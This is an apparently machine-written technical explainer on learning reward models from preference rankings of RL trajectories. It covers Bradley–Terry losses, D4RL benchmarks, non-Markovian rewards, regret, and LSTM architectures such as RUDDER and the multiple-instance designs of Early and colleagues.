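# Neural Network Architectures for Learning Reward Models from Ranked Trajectories

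## What does a reward model learn from ranked trajectories?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step t, the agent receives a state sₜ (for a simulated robot, mostly joint angles and velocities) and chooses an action aₜ (the torques on the joints). Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The return from step t is the sum of all rewards from that step on, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

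For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Anyone can recognise the result, but it is unclear how to compute it from the robot's sensors, and a rough formula often leads to behaviour that maximises the formula but isn't what people want. The paper's method uses human comparisons instead. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, a neural network (the reward model) learns to predict those choices, and the agent trains on the reward that the network outputs.

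The simplest reward model scores each time step on its own. Recurrent, convolutional and transformer models use a longer stretch of behaviour to score each step. All of these models learn from the same labels, and they use the same equation with small changes.

### Segments, labels and the Bradley–Terry model

A trajectory segment σ is a short run of consecutive states and actions. Christiano and colleagues showed people 1.5-second clips in their robot tasks, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the simulator. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used three-second clips of 100 steps. A preference label records which of two segments the person judged better, or that the person judged them equal. Christiano and colleagues also accepted "can't tell" as an answer and discarded those pairs. A scripted teacher can replace the person. This program adds up the benchmark's own reward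 over each segment and labels the segment with the larger sum as better.

Fitting a network to such labels takes a rule that turns per-step rewards into the probability of a choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Each competitor has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths together. For segments, the strength is the exponential of the summed reward. Write r̂ for the network's output and R(σ) for the sum of r̂(sₜ, aₜ) over the steps of σ. The probability that a person prefers σ¹ to σ² is then

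P = exp R(σ¹) / [exp R(σ¹) + exp R(σ²)]

and dividing top and bottom by exp R(σ¹) gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(σ¹) − R(σ²)])).

Only the difference between the sums counts, much as the difference between two Elo ratings predicts a game of chess.

The network's weights come from minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. Let μ be 1 if the person preferred σ¹, 0 if the person preferred σ², and 0.5 for a tie. The loss on one pair is

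−μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P).

Suppose the network's rewards add up to 3.0 over the first segment and 2.0 over the second. The difference of 1.0 gives P = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person preferred the first segment, 1.31 if they preferred the second, and 0.81 for a tie.

When the first segment is preferred, gradient descent on this loss pushes R(σ¹) up and R(σ²) down, both in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. Because R is a plain sum, the reward of every step in the preferred segment gets an equal push, regardless of how much that step influenced the preference. A single comparison therefore contains no information about which step mattered. The network learns to tell steps apart only because similar steps recur in many segments, some preferred and some not.

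The labels also don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every step leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged if the two segments are the same length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the network's output to zero mean and a fixed spread before training the agent on it. The scale of the reward depends on how consistent the labels are. A scripted teacher makes no mistakes, so a network that can reproduce all its choices will keep lowering the loss by moving the sums further apart, until regularisation or the end of training stops it. People do make mistakes, and some of their mistakes are unrelated to how close the two segments are. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. This changes the 0.73 above to 0.71 and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95, which limits the effect of a careless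 click.

One reason to ask people for comparisons instead of scores is that Christiano and colleagues found people gave consistent comparisons much more easily. They also tried fitting a network to the true total reward of each segment. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than fitting comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much.

### Rankings of more than two segments

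A person can also rank K segments. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to learn from such a ranking. One is to apply the Bradley–Terry model to every pair of segments in it. There are K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of three segments gives 3 pairs and a ranking of ten gives 45.

The other is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats the ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all K segments, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three segments in the order 1, 2, 3, with sums R₁, R₂ and R₃, the likelihood is

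exp R₁ / (exp R₁ + exp R₂ + exp R₃) × exp R₂ / (exp R₂ + exp R₃).

When K = 2, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. For three trajectories with sums of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0, the two factors are 0.67 and 0.73, their product is 0.49, and the loss for the whole ranking is 0.72.

Splitting the same ranking into pairs gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.73, which multiply to 0.47 and give a summed loss of 0.75. These results are close to those for the unsplit ranking, but 0.47 is not the probability of a ranking, because the product treats the three comparisons as independent. Three independent comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and two of those are cycles (1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 1, and the reverse) that no ranking can produce. In this example, the cycles take up 13% of the probability.

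Pairs from one ranking are not independent, because once segment 1 is ranked above 2 and 2 above 3, 1 must also rank above 3. The number of redundant labels grows quickly with K, the number of segments ranked. Ten segments have about 3.6 million possible orders, so a ranking of them holds about as much information as 22 yes-or-no answers, yet it yields 45 labels. If the person wrongly puts the worst of the ten first, that one mistake makes nine labels wrong. Treating each pair as a separate judgement therefore overstates the evidence. Splitting pairs from the same ranking between the training and test sets will also make the model look better than it is, so each ranking should go entirely into one set.

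Yu and colleagues note that rankings carry more information than single pairs but take the annotator more effort. Christiano and colleagues collected only pairs, as did Kim and colleagues, so each label in their counts is a separate judgement.

### The per-step network of 2017

For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used a small feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), with two hidden layers of 64 units. It takes the observation and action from one step and outputs one number. A segment's score is the sum of these outputs over all its steps. They trained three such networks on different resamplings of the labels, normalised their outputs and averaged them. They also used the three networks to choose which pairs of clips to show. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. They reported that in some tasks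 this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Learning ran in a loop in which the agent trained on the current reward estimate, people compared clips of its latest behaviour, and the networks trained on the growing set of labels. Christiano and colleagues tested this on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, including tasks with a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". They removed the penalty for large torques because viewers cannot see torque. They also stopped episodes from ending when the robot fell, because an early end gives information about the goal.

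With 700 labels, agents came close to those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward is also high for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they were clearly better because people had been told to prefer an upright robot, which proved to be useful guidance. The human results come from a single run per task, compared with five for the others. The same method taught the hopper to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, without a hand-written reward for backflips.

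Two variations on the original method, both using labels from a scripted teacher, matter for later work. When the teacher compared single steps instead of clips, performance dropped sharply, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. When all the labels were collected at the start of training, the network captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this part could behave bizarrely.

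The experiment is weak evidence about architecture because a network without memory was at no disadvantage. The true rewards in these tasks are quadratic functions of quantities such as position and velocity at the current step, and Christiano and colleagues remarked that a simpler model would have been enough.

### The offline procedure

Most later comparisons of reward models dispense with the loop and work from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. Kim and colleagues proceeded as follows:

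1. Draw pairs of 100-step segments at random from the dataset and label them. The authors did this themselves, with between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset.
2. Fit the reward model to the labels by minimising the cross-entropy loss. Their per-step baseline was again an MLP, now with two layers of 256 units.
3. Run the reward model over every step in the dataset and replace the recorded reward with its output.
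4. Train a policy on the relabelled dataset, then run it in the simulator and measure it by the benchmark's true reward.

Every architecture gets the same labels, data and learning algorithm, so a difference in the final policy should come from the reward model. The drawback is that nobody labels the new policy's behaviour, and training under that condition went wrong in 2017. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of offline procedure on 30 tasks, with labels from crowd workers, and found the resulting policies competitive with those trained on hand-written rewards.

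In step 3, the zero point of the reward, which the labels don't determine, matters when episodes can end early. An agent can increase its return by staying alive if the reward at every timestep is positive, or by ending the episode quickly, for example by falling over, if every reward is negative. Kim and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards using the returns of the best and worst trajectories in the dataset and the maximum episode length, citing stability as the reason.

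Step 4 usually uses Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an algorithm designed for fixed datasets and introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021). Ordinary Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, using the estimated value of the best action in the next state. If that action was never tried in the dataset, its value is a guess, often too high. IQL avoids this problem by evaluating only actions that are in the data.

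It does so with a second function V(s), which estimates how good the better recorded actions in a state are. V is fitted to Q with a squared error that has weight τ where Q is above V and 1 − τ where Q is below. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, their ordinary average is 5, but V is 7 with τ = 0.7, the default in the code of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and 9 with τ = 0.9. Q learns to match r(s, a) + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state and r is the learned reward, which is used only in this step. Last, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, each with weight exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), so better-than-usual actions count for more, by an amount that the constant β sets.

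### D4RL and the normalised score

Most of the datasets come from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection built for offline learning. Work on reward models often uses two of its task families. In the locomotion tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah), a simulated robot has to run forward, and the true reward combines speed, a bonus for staying up and a penalty for effort. In AntMaze, a four-legged ant has to reach a goal in a maze, and the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step.

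| Dataset | How Fu and colleagues made it | Steps in the 2020 release |
|---|---|---|
| medium | One policy, with training stopped early, acts in the simulator | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | Everything the agent did in training up to the "medium" level | 200,920 (Hopper) |
| medium-expert | Equal parts of expert and mediocre behaviour | 2,000,000 |
| AntMaze play | Ant walks between hand-picked starts and goals | 1,000,000 |
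| AntMaze diverse | Ant walks between random starts and goals | 1,000,000 |

The choice of dataset matters for reward learning. A medium-replay dataset mixes clumsy early attempts with fair ones, whereas a random pair from medium-expert often sets an expert clip against a mediocre one, which makes the choice easy. AntMaze is harder because the recorded ant was usually heading somewhere other than the test goal, so a good policy has to join pieces of different journeys. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), an episode in the medium and large mazes can last 1,000 steps. A 100-step clip then covers a tenth of a full-length episode, and the person comparing clips often has to judge progress towards a goal that the ant does not reach.

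Results appear as normalised scores:

100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score).

A score of 0 is the average return of random actions. For locomotion, 100 is the return of an agent trained online with the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm. That return is 3,234 on Hopper, 4,592 on Walker2d and 12,135 on HalfCheetah, so a Hopper policy with a return of 923.5 scores 29.0. Scores can exceed 100 because the reference agent is not the best possible policy. For AntMaze, 100 is the maximum possible score, so the figure is the percentage of episodes in which the ant reaches its goal.

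The per-step MLP looks weaker on this scale than it did in 2017. Kim and colleagues averaged 62 across four Hopper and Walker2d datasets with an MLP trained on human labels, compared with 84 when IQL learned from the true reward.

Scores from different studies should not be combined into one ranking. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) say in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark for offline learning, but it depends on simulator software that nobody maintains any more, so they regenerated its datasets on current versions. On the four medium and large AntMaze datasets, IQL with the true reward averages 29 in their results and 59 in those of Kim and colleagues. The data, the code and the number of runs all differ, and any of them could account for the gap. IQL is also no longer an obvious choice for these mazes, since it averaged 49 over all six regenerated AntMaze datasets,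 while AWAC, an older method, averaged 73. A poor AntMaze score may be due to the policy learner rather than the reward model, so the score under the true reward should be reported alongside every other score.

### What the network receives when it scores a step

The Bradley–Terry model does not require the rewards it sums to be computed from single steps. Christiano and colleagues noted in a footnote that when one observation does not show everything that matters, a recurrent network could compute the reward from the whole sequence so far.

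The architectures differ in the input they use to score each step. For step t, the MLP uses only sₜ and aₜ. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the recurrent design that Kim and colleagues used as a second baseline, uses steps 1 to t. Their Preference Transformer also computes the reward from steps 1 to t, but it multiplies that reward by an importance weight computed from the entire segment, including later steps. The segment's score is the sum of these weighted rewards. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, this reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

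An MLP gives the same combination of state and action the same score wherever it occurs. The other two architectures can score it differently depending on what came before, which makes the reward non-Markovian. If people's choices depend on earlier events in the clip that the current state doesn't record, the MLP receives conflicting labels for inputs it can't distinguish, and can at best learn a compromise between them.

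## When must a reward depend on the past?

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, and non-Markovian if it also depends on what happened earlier. Reinforcement learning normally assumes a Markovian reward. But *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that in many practical tasks, the most natural way to describe the state leaves the reward dependent on the agent's history. The same task can therefore have a Markovian or non-Markovian reward, depending on what its designer included in the state.

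### Rewards with a hidden state

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, wrote the non-Markovian case as the usual sum with one extra input. The return of a trajectory is

G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

Here h is a hidden state that summarises the past and starts from a fixed value h₀. At each step, the rule δ updates h using the current state and action, and R then computes the reward from h, the state and the action. Such a reward model has to learn δ and h₀ as well as R. If R does not depend on h, the reward is Markovian.

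The hidden state h can be very simple. In the tasks that Early and colleagues built, it is a flag for whether the agent has picked up a key, a clock, a charge that grows by 0.02 for every step in a charging zone, or the number of steps a lunar lander has spent on its pad, which determines when it should take off again. The clock matters because a treasure gives a reward of −1 per step until step 50 and +1 per step afterwards.

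They say h can be either a fact about the environment that the viewer sees but the state omits, or something in the viewer's head, such as a bad impression left by an early stumble. The mathematics is the same for both. The formulation requires that h not influence later states. This excludes a key that also opens a door, because the hidden fact then changes where the agent can go.

### The key and the treasure

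In Early and colleagues' Key task, the state is only the agent's position. Each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already visited the key zone, and 0 otherwise. A smaller version with four cells in a ring shows why a per-step model cannot learn this reward. The agent moves clockwise from the key to cell A, the treasure, cell B and back to the key. Clip 1 starts in B and clip 2 starts in A.

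| Step | Clip 1 | h | Reward | Clip 2 | h | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, up | 0 | 0 | A, down | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | key, right | 1 | 0 | treasure, left | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A, down | 1 | 0 | B, up | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | treasure, left | 1 | 1 | key, right | 1 | 0 |

Clip 1 earns 1 and clip 2 earns 0, so a teacher who adds up the true reward prefers clip 1. But both clips contain the same four combinations of cell and action, so a per-step model gives them equal sums, whatever values it assigns to those combinations. The Bradley–Terry model then gives a probability of 0.5 that clip 1 is preferred, and the loss on the pair is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. More labels on such pairs or a bigger network wouldn't change this loss. The pair also doesn't change the weights, because the gradients from the two clips cancel out.

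Adding h as a third input splits the treasure step into two cases, one with the key and one without. A model that gives the case with the key a reward of 5 and everything else 0 has a loss of 0.007.

Exact pairs like this are rare in real datasets. The per-step model usually gives the treasure step some middling value, and it may also give reward to the key cell itself, because clips that include the key are preferred more often. An agent trained on that reward could earn a high reward by standing on the key cell. Early and colleagues found that a per-step network predicted the total reward of their Key trajectories very badly.

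However, a model with memory can only use the steps in its input. If a clip starts after the agent has picked up the key, neither the network nor the person watching can detect the pickup. Labelling whole trajectories, as Early and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but labelling a 100-step segment cut from the middle of a long trajectory does not.

### Putting the missing fact into the state

The designer can add "has the key" to the state, which is simpler than using memory. The reward is then Markovian again, and an MLP can learn it.

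*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines a reward machine as a finite-state automaton with a starting state, rules for moving between states when certain named events occur, and a reward for each move. The Key task needs two machine states, "no key" and "key", and the machine moves from the first to the second when the agent enters the key zone. Adding the state of a perfect machine to the agent's observation makes the environment Markovian.

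However, someone has to name the events, and Early and colleagues note that designers don't typically know in advance which facts about the past matter. Still, it is often easier to list facts that might matter (key held, turns completed, time since the last fall) than to decide what each is worth, and their values can be learned from the labels.

In the locomotion benchmarks, the state already holds most of what a viewer would care about. According to *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), Hopper's state has 11 numbers: the angles and angular velocities of the three joints and the top of the robot, its height, and its horizontal and vertical velocity. The state doesn't include the distance covered, but an MLP can score each step by its horizontal velocity, and those scores add up to the distance. A per-step model can therefore fit the labels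 of a person who judges Hopper clips purely by distance.

Christiano and colleagues could use an MLP for single backflips because a reward for rotating backwards in the air needs no memory. But a reward for exactly two turns per jump depends on how far the robot has rotated since take-off, and the current state doesn't record the angle at which it left the ground. Kim and colleagues taught Hopper double backflips with their Preference Transformer, using 300 human labels collected in three rounds of 100. They report that an agent with a Markovian reward failed to learn them. Their evidence is a video demonstration rather than a measured success rate, and they did not test an MLP with a turn counter added to its input.

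### Do people judge clips by adding up moments?

Even with a complete state, the reward model would need memory if people's judgements depended on the order of events. The usual psychological evidence is the peak–end rule of Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, according to which people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and hardly by its average. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) cites supporting studies of pain during medical procedures, short but happy lives, and satisfaction with material goods.

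Suppose a viewer's impressions at five moments of a clip are 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, and those of another clip are 0, 0, 6, 0, 5. The first clip has the higher sum (15 against 11), but the second has the higher average of peak and final impressions (5.5 against 3). A model can reproduce a preference for the second clip if its hidden state stores the highest impression so far and the latest one, and its reward at each step is the change in their average. The second clip then gets rewards of 0, 0, 6, −3 and 2.5. Its first and fourth moments both have an impression of 0 but earn different rewards, 0 and −3, which no per-step model can express.

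How far the peak–end rule carries over to robot clips is unclear. Most of the evidence concerns people recalling their own experiences, whereas a labeller compares two three-second videos. *PREFAB* (2026), which studies how people annotate their own emotions, adds that peaks and ends are hard to define in continuous episodes with overlapping events. How the clips are shown may matter too. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) showed the two videos side by side, partly to weaken the peak–end effect. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats the rule as a hypothesis, in which a person's opinion of a robot rises to a peak and then drops until the person steps in, rather than declining steadily.

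If people do have this bias, it isn't obvious that an agent should act on it. A reward model that accurately captured their choices would score one spectacular moment and a good finish higher than steady competence. Early and colleagues leave open whether agents should exploit the bias or correct for it, but argue that the reward model has to include the bias either way.

Kim and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They compared their own labels with those of a scripted teacher and found considerable disagreement on every task, which they attributed to the script's failure to capture the context of the behaviour. In one AntMaze pair, the script's label favoured the ant closer to the goal, while the human label favoured the other because the first ant had flipped over. In a Walker2d pair, the script did not account for a fall.

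This shows that people's judgements differ from the benchmark's reward, but it shows much less about whether a reward needs memory. The ant's state includes its body's orientation and velocity, so a per-step reward can penalise lying upside down or heading the wrong way, although the benchmark's formula doesn't. The written instructions to the labellers contain a few criteria that span many steps, such as wandering about or walking on only one leg. They also contain overrides. For example, a Hopper clip with an unsteady landing should lose even if the robot got further. A per-step model can approximate an override with a large penalty, but the total penalty grows with the number of steps the bad posture lasts.

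Later work confirms that the source of the labels matters, but doesn't connect this to whether the reward depends on the past. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one combination of the Preference Transformer with an offline learner did much worse on scripted labels than on human ones. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) compared crowd labels with synthetic ones on simulated standing, walking and running. Synthetic labels were sometimes a good substitute, and policies could perform similarly even when the two sets of labels did not agree strongly, so a high disagreement rate is a poor measure of how wrong a reward model will be.

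### Regret instead of summed reward

A rival account keeps the per-step sum and changes what goes into it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2023), propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the return that an optimal policy would collect from state s. In a task without randomness, the regret of a segment is

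V*(first state) − [sum of rewards + V*(last state)].

In a maze where every step has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away, V* = −5 at the start. A clip of two steps towards the goal has a total reward of −2 and ends where V* = −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A clip of two steps in the wrong direction also has a total reward of −2 but ends where V* = −7, so its regret is 4. If preferences depend on summed reward, a viewer should be indifferent between these clips. If they depend on regret, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the viewer prefers the first with probability 0.98.

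Knox and colleagues tested this on a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid to make a delivery. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first learned the rules and the rewards, expressed in dollars, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out labels, the cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the segment whose position had improved more.

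Regret has a modest advantage. A loss of 0.57 means that the model typically gave the recorded answer a probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for summed reward, so much of what people chose remains unexplained. Some of the loss comes from "same" answers, each of which has a loss of at least ln 2. With roughly 180 labels or more, both accounts always produced near-optimal policies, although regret usually kept a small lead. The evidence comes from one small grid world whose reward the labellers had learned beforehand.

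A network doesn't need memory to model regret, because regret can be computed from terms that each depend only on the current state and action. The segment's regret is also the negative sum of A*(sₜ, aₜ) over its steps, where the optimal advantage A* is the change in return from taking that action instead of the best one (zero for the best action, negative for all others). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, showed that if people judge by regret, the standard training procedure makes a per-step network approximate A*, even though its output is usually called a reward. If the approximation is exact, an agent that maximises it still learns an optimal policy. Errors become harmful when the best action in a state no longer scores zero, because an agent may then find a loop that earns reward for ever.

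Using regret doesn't solve the MLP's problem in the Key task. The best action depends on whether the agent has the key, so A* does too, but the state doesn't include that information.

### Could a sequence model be fitting regret?

Labellers' preferences could reflect regret rather than summed reward, especially in AntMaze. The true reward there is zero until the ant reaches the goal, so summed reward barely distinguishes most clips, and labellers who favour the ant heading for the goal are judging something close to regret. Kim and colleagues observed that the learned reward rose as the ant approached the goal and stayed low when it got stuck and flipped, as expected from a model of progress. They suggest combining their approach with the regret model in future work.

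But an MLP can represent regret too, if the state is complete. If a sequence model beats it on such labels, the likely reason is that progress is easier to learn from a stretch of movement than from one state and a set of torques, which have only a tiny effect within 0.03 seconds. That would be a good practical reason to use a sequence model, but it wouldn't be evidence that human judgement depends on history.

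*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes an intermediate account, in which people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, the reward in the clip plus what they believe will follow it. Unlike regret, this doesn't subtract the value of the starting point, so the last state has a special role that a plain sum over steps can't reproduce. If a sequence model puts extra weight on the end of a clip, it may have learned a peak–end bias or a belief about the future, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

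In a task where the state is complete, clips like the two in the ring could distinguish between these accounts. If both clips contain the same states and actions in a different order, they tie on summed reward and on regret. If people still consistently preferred one, that would mean they care about the order or about where the clip ends. Using clips that also end the same way would isolate the effect of order. Kim and colleagues drew their pairs at random, which almost never produces such a match.

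## How do recurrent networks recover rewards from a whole trajectory?

A per-step network fails on the Key task because it cannot store whether the agent has picked up the key. A recurrent network can store this in its hidden state, a short list of numbers that it carries from one step to the next. It reads the trajectory one step at a time and updates the hidden state with the same learned rule at each step. The hidden state corresponds to h in the non-Markovian formula, and the update rule corresponds to δ.

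### How an LSTM stores an event

The usual recurrent network in reward learning is the LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Besides the hidden state h, it has a cell c that serves as the longer-term store. At step t, the network uses the new input and hₜ₋₁ to compute a candidate value uₜ between −1 and 1 and three gates between 0 and 1. For each number in the store, the update is

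cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜuₜ and hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ).

The forget gate f sets how much of the cell's old value is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate value is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell's value passes to the hidden state.

In the Key task, f could be near 1 and i near 0 everywhere except in the key zone, where f is near 0 and i and u are near 1. The cell then stays at 0 until the agent reaches the key, jumps to about 1, and keeps that value for the rest of the episode. In the Charger task, where the treasure's value grows with time spent in a charging zone, f could stay near 1 throughout and the product of i and u could be 0.02 for each step in the zone, so the cell adds up the charge.

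The forget gate also determines how far back training can reach. When a reward at step 90 depends on an event at step 10, the correction passes back through 80 updates, each of which multiplies it by f. About 45% of the correction remains if f is 0.99, but only 0.02% if f is 0.9.

### RUDDER's differences of predicted returns

LSTMs were used to turn whole-trajectory scores into step rewards before they were applied to human preferences. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) addresses tasks in which the environment gives a reward only at the end of an episode, so the agent can't easily tell which action led to it. The method trains an LSTM to predict the final return at every step and uses the change in the prediction from one step to the next as the reward. If the predictions are 2, 2, 9 and 9, the rewards for the second, third and fourth steps are 0, 7 and 0.

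The training loss in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) has two squared-error terms, one for the prediction at the last step and one averaged over the predictions at all steps. The second term matters because the rewards are differences between those intermediate predictions. In this version, the LSTM has no working forget or output gate, so whatever enters the cell stays there.

A feed-forward network could also predict the return at each step, but it would have to make each prediction separately from the current state. Suppose the expected return is 10 throughout, and the network predicts 10.3, 9.8 and 10.1. The differences between successive predictions, which serve as rewards, are then −0.5 and 0.3, even though nothing happened at those steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that an LSTM's prediction tends to stay constant unless the network stores something new, and that its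 errors at neighbouring steps are similar enough to mostly cancel. They also gave the network the changes between successive states as input, so that it couldn't predict the outcome from a late state alone without using the action that caused it.

They proved that moving reward around within an episode leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the total reward stays the same and there is no discounting. Under these conditions, placing reward poorly slows learning but doesn't make the goal wrong. On 52 Atari games, the method learned faster than its PPO baseline in 32 and slower in 20. Its final scores were higher in 29 and lower in 23. The gains were largest in games with long delays. They warn that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce spurious rewards.

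### Trajectories as bags of steps

Early and colleagues brought the LSTM into reward modelling through multiple instance learning, a field in which the training data consists of bags of instances and only the bags have labels. For example, a pathologist's diagnosis covers a whole tissue slide, and the model has to work out which patches of the image account for it. In reward modelling, the trajectory is the bag, its steps are the instances, its return is the bag's label, and the rewards of the steps are the unknown instance labels.

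Simple multiple-instance models treat a bag as an unordered collection of independent items, just as a per-step reward model treats a trajectory. Other multiple-instance models connect the items with graph networks or transformers. Early and colleagues considered these a poor fit because they don't carry a hidden state forward in time, and chose LSTMs instead.

All their models minimise the squared difference between a trajectory's true and predicted returns. Each model has a feature extractor, which turns each step into 32 numbers in the navigation tasks, and a head network, which produces the output. The per-step baseline connects the two directly and adds up the outputs, while the other models put an LSTM between them.

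The Embedding Space LSTM, an existing design from multiple instance learning, reads the whole trajectory and predicts the return by applying a head network to the last hidden state. It does not output a reward for each step, so Early and colleagues computed rewards afterwards by applying the head network to the hidden state at every step and taking the difference between successive predicted returns, much as in RUDDER.

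Unlike in RUDDER, the training loss depends only on the last prediction. If the predicted return is 30 at step 50, −5 at step 51 and correct at step 100, the loss is zero, even though step 51 has been assigned a reward of −35. The training trajectories in the navigation tasks were all 100 steps long, so the head network was never trained on the earlier hidden states from which it later had to predict partial returns.

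The Instance Space LSTM uses the same parts, but its head network outputs the reward for each step, and the predicted return is the sum of these rewards. If the true return is 10 and the sum is 8, the gradient raises each of the 100 rewards equally and then propagates back through the hidden state to earlier steps. If the network outputs a reward of −35 at one step, its rewards at other steps now have to offset it in every trajectory where it occurs. The benefit is that the loss acts directly on the rewards that the agent will later receive.

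Even with a recurrent network, the loss depends only on the sum of the predicted rewards. An LSTM could store the return as it accumulates and output all of it at step 100, and the loss would be just as low. A recurrent model can therefore predict returns very well while assigning rewards to the wrong steps. A per-step network can't defer rewards this way.

The third design is the Concatenated Skip Connection (CSC) Instance Space LSTM. In the Instance Space LSTM, the head network receives only the hidden state, which must therefore hold both the relevant history and everything about the current step that affects the reward. The skip connection also passes the current step's features directly to the head network. In the Key task, the hidden state then only needs to record whether the agent has the key, because the head network can get the agent's position from the features.

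### The five tasks and their labels

Four of the five are navigation tasks in which the state contains only the agent's position: Key, Charger, Timer and Moving. In Timer, the treasure turns positive after step 50, and in Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side. The fifth is Lunar Lander, in which the craft must also hover after taking off again.

A program computed all the return labels from the true reward function. For each navigation task, Early and colleagues generated random walks and kept 5,000, discarding any whose outcome was already common in the dataset. In the Key task, for instance, at most a quarter of the walks they kept could miss the key. Random behaviour almost never succeeds in Lunar Lander, so they used 9,762 trajectories from training agents that had access to the true reward. Real datasets are rarely this well balanced, and a person labelling them would have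 to watch thousands of episodes.

Every LSTM had a hidden state of just two numbers, which is enough for these tasks in principle and easy to plot. But such a small hidden state makes the tasks harder for the designs without a skip connection than a larger one would, so the results may overstate how much the skip connection helps in general.

### How well the rewards came back

The table gives mean squared errors on held-out trajectories, with the error in the return before the slash and the error in the reward per step after it.

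| Task | Per-step network | Embedding Space LSTM | Instance Space LSTM | CSC Instance Space LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 / 0.217 | 3.151 / 101.8 | 7.313 / 0.263 | 0.605 / 0.073 |
| Moving | 22.24 / 0.068 | 13.04 / 3.033 | 11.13 / 0.069 | 5.307 / 0.026 |
| Key | 7.764 / 0.011 | 0.360 / 0.010 | 0.488 / 0.002 | 0.391 / 0.001 |
| Charger | 7.783 / 0.025 | 0.689 / 0.037 | 0.628 / 0.005 | 0.125 / 0.001 |
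| Lunar Lander | 2.297 / 7.484 | 0.416 / 120.2 | 1.223 / 9.336 | 0.501 / 7.365 |

The Lunar Lander row uses returns divided by 100, and its reward errors are in units of 10⁻⁵, so it can't be compared with the other rows. The figures are averages over ten training runs, or over the best five for Lunar Lander.

Every LSTM predicted returns better than the per-step network on every task. On Key, the typical error (the square root of the table's figure) fell from 2.8 to between 0.6 and 0.7. On Timer, it fell from 11.4 to 0.8 with the skip connection.

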